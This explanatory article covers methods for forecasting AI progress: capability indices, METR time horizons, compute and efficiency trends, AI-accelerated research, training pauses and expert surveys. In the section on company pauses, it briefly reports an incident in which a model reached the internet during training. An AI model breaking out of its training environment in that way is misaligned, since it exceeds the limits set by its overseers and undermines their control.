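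A fitting program finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores. It can compare models that have no test in common, such as an old model scored on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, and a new one scored on FrontierMath. To do this, it uses other models with scores on both benchmarks, or on tests in between, to estimate how much the two differ in difficulty. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI uses the same method, with newer data and larger numbers.

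The capability of record-setting models rose in roughly a straight line over time, even though the program had no information about release dates. The rise was 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). Continuing the line gives about 4.4 units by October 2028, three years after the researchers made the forecast. They give the three-year increase as 1.65 units in the text and 1.8 in a chart caption, and the larger figure fits better with 4.4. They call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

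One way to interpret a forecast on this scale is to convert it back into a benchmark score. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2:

| | Capability | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 15% |
| One year later | 3.20 | 35% |
| Two years later | 3.75 | 62% |
| Three years later | 4.30 | 83% |

This method works best for benchmarks with results from many models. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model has done well yet. A single capability score also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their scores implied, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

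The researchers also converted capability into a time horizon, using models that METR had measured:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The conversion from the capability index to the time horizon accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. If the index rises by 0.55 units a year, the conversion implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks if every hour is counted or 48 weeks if a week is 40 working hours. Neither matches 17 weeks, so it is safer to forecast the index and convert it separately.

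### The speed-up of 2024

A straight line only approximated the trend, because the pace had changed. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, it fit best with the bend in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterward, 1.95 times as fast. For the invented benchmark, the slower pace would give a score of 60 percent after three years, and the faster pace would give 92 percent.

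On its own, this is weak evidence of a lasting change. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. The real data also fell just short of the twofold increase they had required for a detection. However, METR's time horizons also show signs of acceleration. METR had already suggested in its first report that horizons might be doubling every three to five months since 2024, instead of every seven, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this was based on only six data points. The two series cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent, but they use different tests and methods.

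Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts ECI growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, around 90 percent faster than before. The faster pace lasted, with a later Epoch AI estimate, using data to September 2026, of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, the best model as of September 2026, scored 167. Another three years at 14 points a year would bring the record to about 209, or to 191 at the earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

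Some evidence suggests that the pace has increased again, at least at one company. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that on the index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also close to twice the earlier pace, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

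Whether the line bends a second time depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. After a single jump, the record would keep rising by 14 points a year, to 209 in September 2029. If the whole field had doubled its pace, the record would reach about 251 by then.

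The doubling is not yet a safe assumption. METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders also can't examine the case properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A forecast about public models should rely mainly on results from public models, with some extra probability on high values because stronger models already exist inside companies.

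### Exponential growth or an S-curve

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so some forecasters prefer an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. A benchmark score has a known maximum, and fitting the trend to the score's log-odds already accounts for it. But forecasters don't know whether a time horizon has a ceiling or where it would be, and they can't find out from early data.

Suppose a horizon has grown to 8 hours and has been doubling about every four months. Three curves that all pass through 8 hours today give these values, in hours:

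| Curve | One year ago | Eight months ago | Four months ago | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 64 | 4,096 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 1.01 | 2.01 | 4.02 | 61 | 805 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours | 1.08 | 2.13 | 4.17 | 41 | 98 |

The curves' values for past dates differ by at most 8 percent, but METR's measurements can be off by a factor of two. Even a skilled forecaster therefore couldn't tell from the measurements which curve is right, although the curves' forecasts for the third year differ more than 40-fold.

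METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the Time Horizon 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and finds that four curves fit about equally well. One is a plain exponential, two allow growth to speed up, and one levels off. When the analyst used each curve to predict whether models would pass particular tasks, all four had a Brier score of about 0.067. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three all reach it eventually.

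A METR researcher replied that the older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably count against some of these curves. The analyst refitted all four with the older data and found that they still fit about equally well. Forecasters still need a longer series, not a more elaborate curve. Until a slowdown shows in the data, the exponential is a reasonable central forecast because it needs the fewest assumptions. A possible ceiling belongs in the lower part of the probability distribution, and giving it more weight requires a reason from outside the data, such as a limit on computing power.

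### How wide the range should be

A statistics program can calculate how precisely the data determine the fitted line, but not the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong period or that the trend will change. In METR's data, the error from those two sources is much larger than the uncertainty in the fitted line.

Expressing each as a standard deviation in doublings makes their sizes comparable. The figures below start from Opus 4.5 and use METR's 95 percent intervals for its time horizon and for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days). They give equal weight to METR's three periods.

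| Source of error | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitted doubling time | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Choice of period | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| All three combined | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The combined size of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it depends mostly on the largest one. After three years, the first two rows alone would give an 80 percent range of about a factor of 2.5 above and below the central forecast. Including the choice of period widens the range to a factor of 14.

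With equal weights, the central forecast is a horizon of about 40 hours after one year, with an 80 percent range from 15 to 108. After three years it is about 2,300 hours, with a range from 170 to 32,000. The three-year range makes a horizon below four working weeks unlikely, but it barely constrains the upper end. It also leaves out any pace slower than the 2019 trend or faster than the one since 2024, so its tails should be wider still.

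Forecasters can start by weighting the recent and older slopes equally, then adjust the weights in light of evidence. The recent slope reflects how companies train models now, but it depends on few models and perhaps on one innovation. The older slope has held through several changes of method. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of computing budgets. For a forecast one year ahead, it makes sense to put most of the weight on recent data. The older slope deserves more weight in a three-year forecast because whatever caused the speed-up has more time to run out.

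### Testing the method on past data

Backtesting checks a forecasting method against past results. The forecaster picks a cut-off date, makes a forecast using only information available by then, and compares it with what happened. The forecast must use the benchmark version and scores from that date, without later corrections.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to capability data from before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated capabilities over the next year. They chose this date as a hard case because it came just before OpenAI's o1 introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The result is encouraging because a major change of method led to only a small error, but a change in pace has little time to add up in one year.

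METR's original series allows a similar test. In early 2025 the record time horizon was 56 minutes, set by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it had kept to the established trend of doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 137 minutes when Opus 4.5 was released nine months later. METR measured 289 minutes on the same version of the test, about twice the forecast. Doubling every four months, a faster pace suggested by only six data points, would have given a closer forecast of about 266 minutes. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so neither forecast was clearly wrong.

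The same slope was less accurate over nearly three years. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. Doubling that every 196.5 days gives 2.4 hours by February 2026, a fifth of the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. Nobody was measuring time horizons in 2023, so this isn't a true backtest. The comparison favours the trend, because METR calculated the slope partly from later models.

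Forecasts from training compute have a longer record of tests. Owen set aside the largest models and predicted their scores from models trained with about a tenth of the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for single BIG-Bench tasks. The second error is still better than guessing, but 18 points either way covers more than a third of the scale. The forecaster also has to estimate how much compute the next model will be trained with, which adds an error that Owen's test didn't include.

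A 2025 study compared six methods of forecasting the performance of agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score, as one can do with the ECI. The study forecast that by early 2026 agents would solve 55 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little capability elicitation and 85 percent with a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 81 percent, so the higher forecast was about 4 points too high, somewhat closer than the median human forecast of 88 percent.

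Such an error is larger than it looks near the top of the scale, where the difference between 81 and 85 percent is as large in log-odds as the difference between 50 and 57 percent. The benchmark's faulty tests may also have contributed to the error. If no model could pass the roughly 82 problems whose tests reject correct solutions, the maximum score would be about 84 percent, and a curve that levels off at 100 percent would overshoot. Models that had seen the published solutions could still score higher, so the true maximum is unclear.

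These tests cover different quantities and only a few dates, and the longest proper test looks about a year ahead. They support a forecast range of several points for an average over many tasks and about a factor of two for a time horizon after a year. Nobody has a good three-year backtest, because few benchmarks last that long. People also choose which benchmarks to study after seeing the results, and they tend to choose ones on which models improved, so published tests probably make steady improvement look more common than it is.

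### Are the curves laws?

Critics argue that people treat METR's trend line as a law of nature, when it is a summary of past results. One complaint is that the line depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The task topics are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps unintentionally. A commenter agreed that the measurements are noisy and open to gaming, but argued that this hardly weakens the conclusion that horizons have grown exponentially.

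Both are right, but they cover different periods. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 1,059 days, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. If the ratio between the two measurements were off by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time would be between 122 and 159 days. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days, or one doubling every 62 days. The same error would put this doubling time anywhere from 34 to more than 400 days.

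*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better to users. A forecaster shouldn't announce a new trend, or the end of an old one, because of a single new point.

The shape of the fitted curve can also change a model's estimated horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical performance was better than the real one, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit failures on easy tasks. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.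 He still stood by the core results, and horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study appeared.

Naam instead objects that the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is growing. At OpenAI, the length of internal task that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. But four months is also a short window, and the objection about noise applies to Naam's slope as much as to METR's. His figures are a strong reason to forecast performance on real work from past performance on real work, once there is enough data, but they give little reason to expect a slowdown on the benchmarks.

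Underestimates have been at least as common as overestimates. In early 2026, a forecaster who has since joined METR calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after making her own forecasts, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Critics who reject the trend line still need another forecast, and their usual one, that progress will soon slow, would have been less accurate than the trend line in every year since 2023.

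Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a doubling of the pace across all models usually became detectable within two to three months, but the false alarm rate was 38 percent. At that rate, if the pace doubles in one period out of four and the method always detects it, slightly more than half of the alarms will still be false. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look at the data before anyone changes the forecast.

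## Checking whether the causes of a trend will last

A forecaster who extends a trend for three years assumes that developers will keep adding computing power and finding better methods about as fast as before. The forecaster can easily check part of this assumption against the data centres that companies are already building. For the rest, the forecaster can at least calculate how much the forecast would change if an input grew faster or more slowly than expected.

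### Chips, buildings, money and data

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast the main inputs are growing:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |
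| AI companies' revenue | about 3-fold |

The figure for training compute is the least current, because few estimates exist for models released since 2024.

Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If a company's training runs grow 5-fold a year and its stock of chips 3.3-fold, the runs take up a larger share of the chips each year. OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments, so it could raise that share considerably. At those growth rates, the share would reach about 35 percent after three years, leaving a smaller share for the experiments that lead to better methods.

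Construction plans give a firmer figure up to early 2028. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest data centre imply growth of about 2.6-fold a year from May 2026 to January 2028, compared with 3.3-fold since August 2024. The figure could rise, because a company can build a site in less time than that or train one model across several sites. A shortage of memory chips or electricity would probably show up first as delays at these sites.

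After that date, compute growth depends mostly on money and permission to build. Investors, rather than customers, fund most AI company spending, so budgets could change much faster than revenue. Local opponents are already stopping some construction, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects stopped this way in the first three months of 2026.

No comparable growth rate is available for training data, because companies don't publish what they spend on it. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in methods is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-time gain, but developers can keep producing new exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may help design them. Data is therefore less likely to set a hard limit on abilities that a program can check.

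### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If it triples, the same result takes a third of the compute. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list are far apart:

| What the estimate covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold |
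| Pretraining in general | 3-fold |
| All of training | 3.5-fold |
| All of training, a later estimate | 10-fold |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Post-training has improved a lot, so an estimate that includes it should be higher than one for pretraining alone. Model size also matters, because some new methods help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who made the two lowest estimates, found this pattern in pretraining. If compute stopped growing, such methods would add less than they have so far.

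The two estimates for all of training still differ almost threefold. Researchers usually can't observe efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of a capability gain came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Suppose models improve as much as they would have from a 15-fold increase in compute with no change in methods. Efficiency then grew 3-fold if compute grew 5-fold, but 5-fold if compute grew only 3-fold. Developers have disclosed so little about their training since 2024 that either could be true of recent models.

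### What slower compute growth would cost

Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which makes it possible to put both inputs into one calculation. If compute grows c-fold a year and efficiency a-fold, a simple model of progress on the ECI is

points per year = k × log₁₀(c × a)

where k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. With 5-fold growth in compute, 3-fold growth in efficiency and a gain of 15 points a year, k is 15 / log₁₀(15), or about 13. If compute growth then drops to 2.5-fold, the gain falls to 13 × log₁₀(7.5), or about 11 points a year.

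With 6-fold growth in efficiency, k is about 10, and the same slowdown leaves about 12 points a year. The loss is smaller because compute had accounted for less of the progress.

To check these numbers, we can use Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 ECI points each time compute rises by a factor of e, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. At that slope, a gain of 15 points a year needs a tenfold increase in effective compute. Compute and efficiency therefore can't have grown 5-fold and 3-fold at once, because effective compute would then have grown 15-fold. Growth of 3.3-fold in compute and 3-fold in efficiency would fit. The slope may be too high, though, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods.

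The simple model also assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that progress in methods comes from experiments, which need compute. If E is the compute for experiments and A is algorithmic efficiency, their model is

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

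Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. These are logarithmic growth rates, so half of 5-fold growth is 2.2-fold (the square root of 5), and 2.5-fold growth is 57 percent of the original rate. Efficiency growth would slow by the same proportion, from 3-fold to about 1.9-fold a year. The gain on the ECI then depends heavily on which assumption is right:

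| Efficiency growth before the slowdown | Points per year before | After, if efficiency growth is unaffected | After, if efficiency growth also slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 11.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the same in both rows because all progress in this model ultimately comes from compute.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. This moves the projected arrival of an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slower growth.

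The evidence for the model is thin. Time horizons and compute have both grown steadily since 2019, but any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional, whatever the cause. The researchers also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation. But models in the same family use the same methods, so the comparison can't show whether more compute leads to better methods. A three-year forecast should allow for both columns of the table.

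### AI systems that speed up AI research

The calculation by Whitfill and colleagues treats compute as the only limit on discovery, so it leaves out AI systems as researchers. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this omission may already be serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Faster growth in compute for experiments, which drives discovery in the model above, could still have caused it.

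METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other factors probably contributed in late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the pace was only 1.4 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The 1.4 figure is more relevant for forecasting the best model from any company, and it would raise a pace of 15 ECI points a year to 21.

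Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates were accurate for the whole research process, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two, unless something else was holding it back. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

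The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses such productivity gains to forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its developers anchor the forecast in three ways: by time horizon, by company revenue and by how much AI speeds up programming. They prefer the last because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a programmer.

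In a simplified version of the model, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a fixed interval. One developer puts the present speed-up at 2-fold, the interval at five months and the speed-up needed at 20-fold. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from 1.2-fold, the top of the range METR measured in one study, it takes 33 months, though METR thought that study was biased toward low values. The developer gets similar dates from all three anchors, but each includes his own guesses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate measurements.

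Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would become strong enough to sustain itself, so that progress kept accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Their condition is

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is assumed to be 1, since both seem to have grown about 3-fold a year. Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

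The researchers estimate that each one-point rise in the ECI has actually raised engineers' productivity by 9 percent or less. The ECI rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, AI went from having no clear effect on engineers' productivity to quadrupling it, according to Anthropic's own staff. The 16th root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9 percent. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

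This conclusion depends on the disputed efficiency estimates. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7 percent, so the feedback would already be strong enough at 9 percent. But if engineers were only twice as productive, each point would have added 4 percent, which is below both thresholds.

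The pace of progress can't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and shows that progress can be rapid while feedback is below it. Feedback can also pass the threshold before anyone notices faster progress.

Even feedback above the threshold might soon run out. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 percent, but further improvements to it can never bring the total reduction above 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but Zvi notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

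AI may also speed up its own progress mainly on tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's internal work supports this. Forecasts of benchmark scores should therefore allow for more of this speedup than forecasts of performance in ordinary jobs.

### When companies decide to slow down

The developers of the AI Futures Model assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, but in 2026 two of the leading companies chose to go slower. One of them, OpenAI, announced in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time safety concerns had led the company to pause any part of its development.

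The second pause followed the September incident in which a model reached the internet during training. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Anyone who updated a forecast between those dates could easily have assumed that training was still paused.

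Anthropic's slowdown was still in effect at the end of November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make its successors more capable.

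A single six-week pause barely changes a forecast. At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points. If time horizons double every four months, a model released six weeks late will have a horizon about 21 percent below the trend for its release date. The effect on the record is usually smaller, because another company can set it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause affects the record most when all of these companies pause at the same time.

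Waiting periods add up because they apply to every new model. Suppose a company takes four months to produce each generation and can't start on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 10 percent. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would slow it by 33 to 42 percent. These are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

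Outsiders can't verify most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anyone writing a forecast question about a pause should therefore specify which public statement will settle it.

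Companies can also hold back a finished model. Tech Trenches cites a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June. METR learned of three more internal models whose training ended between July and October, and Anthropic has since put some public releases on hold. A trend fitted to release dates already includes the usual delay between training and release, so a forecaster needs to adjust only for changes in that delay.

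### Which causes matter after one year and after three

Expressing each possible change in ECI points makes it easier to see which ones deserve attention. The estimates below are differences from a forecast that continues at 15 points a year, and they assume that each change affects all the leading developers:

| Change | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause | −2 | −2 |
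| Release delays four months longer than usual | −5 | −5 |
| Compute growth halves to 2.5-fold after the first year | 0 | −6 to −13 |
| Progress runs at 1.4 times the usual pace | +6 | +18 |
| Progress runs at twice the usual pace | +15 | +45 |

For a one-year forecast, the main things to check are which models have already finished training, whether their developers plan to release them, and whether recent progress has sped up. Slower construction will have little effect by then, because companies will train most of the models released that year on chips they already have or will receive within months. A shortage of money, electricity or training data would usually take longer than a year to affect the best public model.

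Over three years, the speed of AI-assisted research matters most, and the range is wide because even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, couldn't narrow it much. Unlike the other causes, pauses can only delay progress, so they belong in the lower part of the distribution. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to a six-month industry-wide halt, the forecast should be 7.5 points lower in a fifth of the outcomes. Lowering every outcome by the average of 1.5 points would hide that risk.

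Forecasters can become more certain about compute as time passes. Most of the largest data centers for 2029 should be under construction by early 2028, and forecasters can then count them instead of assuming a growth rate.

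## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and AI systems

Some parts of a three-year forecast can't come from measurements. No data series shows how likely the leading companies are to halt training together for six months, for example, because they have never done it. Forecasters also have to rely on judgement when nobody has tested models on the ability in question, or when they have a specific reason to think a trend will break. A milestone such as the proof of a famous conjecture is hard to forecast because it either happens or it doesn't, which leaves no earlier scores to extend.

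The usual way to collect such judgements is expert elicitation. The organisers choose the participants, word the questions, decide what data to provide, collect answers and reasons, combine the answers and repeat the survey later. They can make mistakes at any of these steps.

### Choosing the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), and recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (*Introducing LEAP*). The institute also surveys 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

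The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared the four groups in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers an earlier tournament with 169 participants, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, though both underestimated AI progress.

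Access to information may matter more than profession. Only 20 of LEAP's industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A panel for one-year forecasts needs more insiders, who know about unreleased models. But insiders may have to keep quiet about what they know and may profit from optimism.

Every panel is partly self-selected, because people who care about a subject are more likely to accept an invitation. LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies. The institute weighted their answers to represent the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age can't remove the effect of an unusual interest in forecasting. One inexpensive check is to ask people who decline the survey a single question and compare their answers with the panel's.

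### Wording the question

Respondents can answer two similar questions very differently. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses the forecasts of 352 AI experts whom Katja Grace surveyed in 2016. The experts expected machines to do every task better than people, and at lower cost, many decades before machines could take over every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. A survey organiser can measure this effect by giving each half of the panel a different wording. If the answers differ, the gap is part of the uncertainty in the forecast.

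LEAP had a different wording problem, because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. The institute therefore described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and decided that the panel would later judge which came closest. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The average answer was 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress, and in November 2025 the institute reported these figures as the chances of each scenario.

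Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out two errors. The report left out the words "best match", and the world could fall well short of the rapid scenario while still being closer to it than to the other two. The more serious error was treating the share of a panel that will vote for something as the probability that it will happen. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election.

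Two invented experts show why nobody can recover the probabilities from the answers:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 21.5% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 80% | 100% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 0% |
| Answer to LEAP's question | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Expert A's answer is 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 15 = 21.5. Expert B thinks rapid progress is more than twice as likely as A does, but gives the same answer because B trusts the panel to judge correctly.

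The institute corrected the report and the forum post to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. In the discussion, Connacher Murphy of the institute defended the "best match" wording. He said the panel could understand it and that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities. The new wording describes the answers accurately, but it can't provide the probabilities people wanted. The survey could have obtained those by asking for the chance that more than half the panel would choose "rapid".

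### Showing data and asking for quantiles

Respondents need the latest value of whatever they are forecasting, or some will start from a wrong one, but the value they see also influences their answers. LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030 and gave a baseline of 2 percent, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1 percent. The median forecast was 18 percent, nine times the baseline respondents were shown. With the later figure, they would have said about 37 percent if they were multiplying the baseline, but might have given the same answer if they were imagining offices in 2030. Organisers should therefore record the data they showed and ask again when an important figure changes.

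For quantities, LEAP's experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. On the question about work hours, the typical expert's 25th percentile was 9 percent, meaning they saw a three-in-four chance of at least that much. For events, such as AI substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the experts give a single probability.

The 25 and 75 percent values don't show how likely people think extreme outcomes are. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely but dangerous ability should also ask for the 5 and 95 percent values, preferably before the median, because people who state a best guess first tend to set their other values close to it.

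### Reasons and discussion

Written reasons let an organiser tell whether two people disagree about the future or have read the question differently. They also take time. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. Of the superforecasters' explanations, 47 percent were longer than 100 words, compared with 25 percent of the experts'.

Organisers can also use respondents' reasons to write new questions, so that the survey isn't limited to the organisers' own ideas. LEAP asked respondents to describe the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey.

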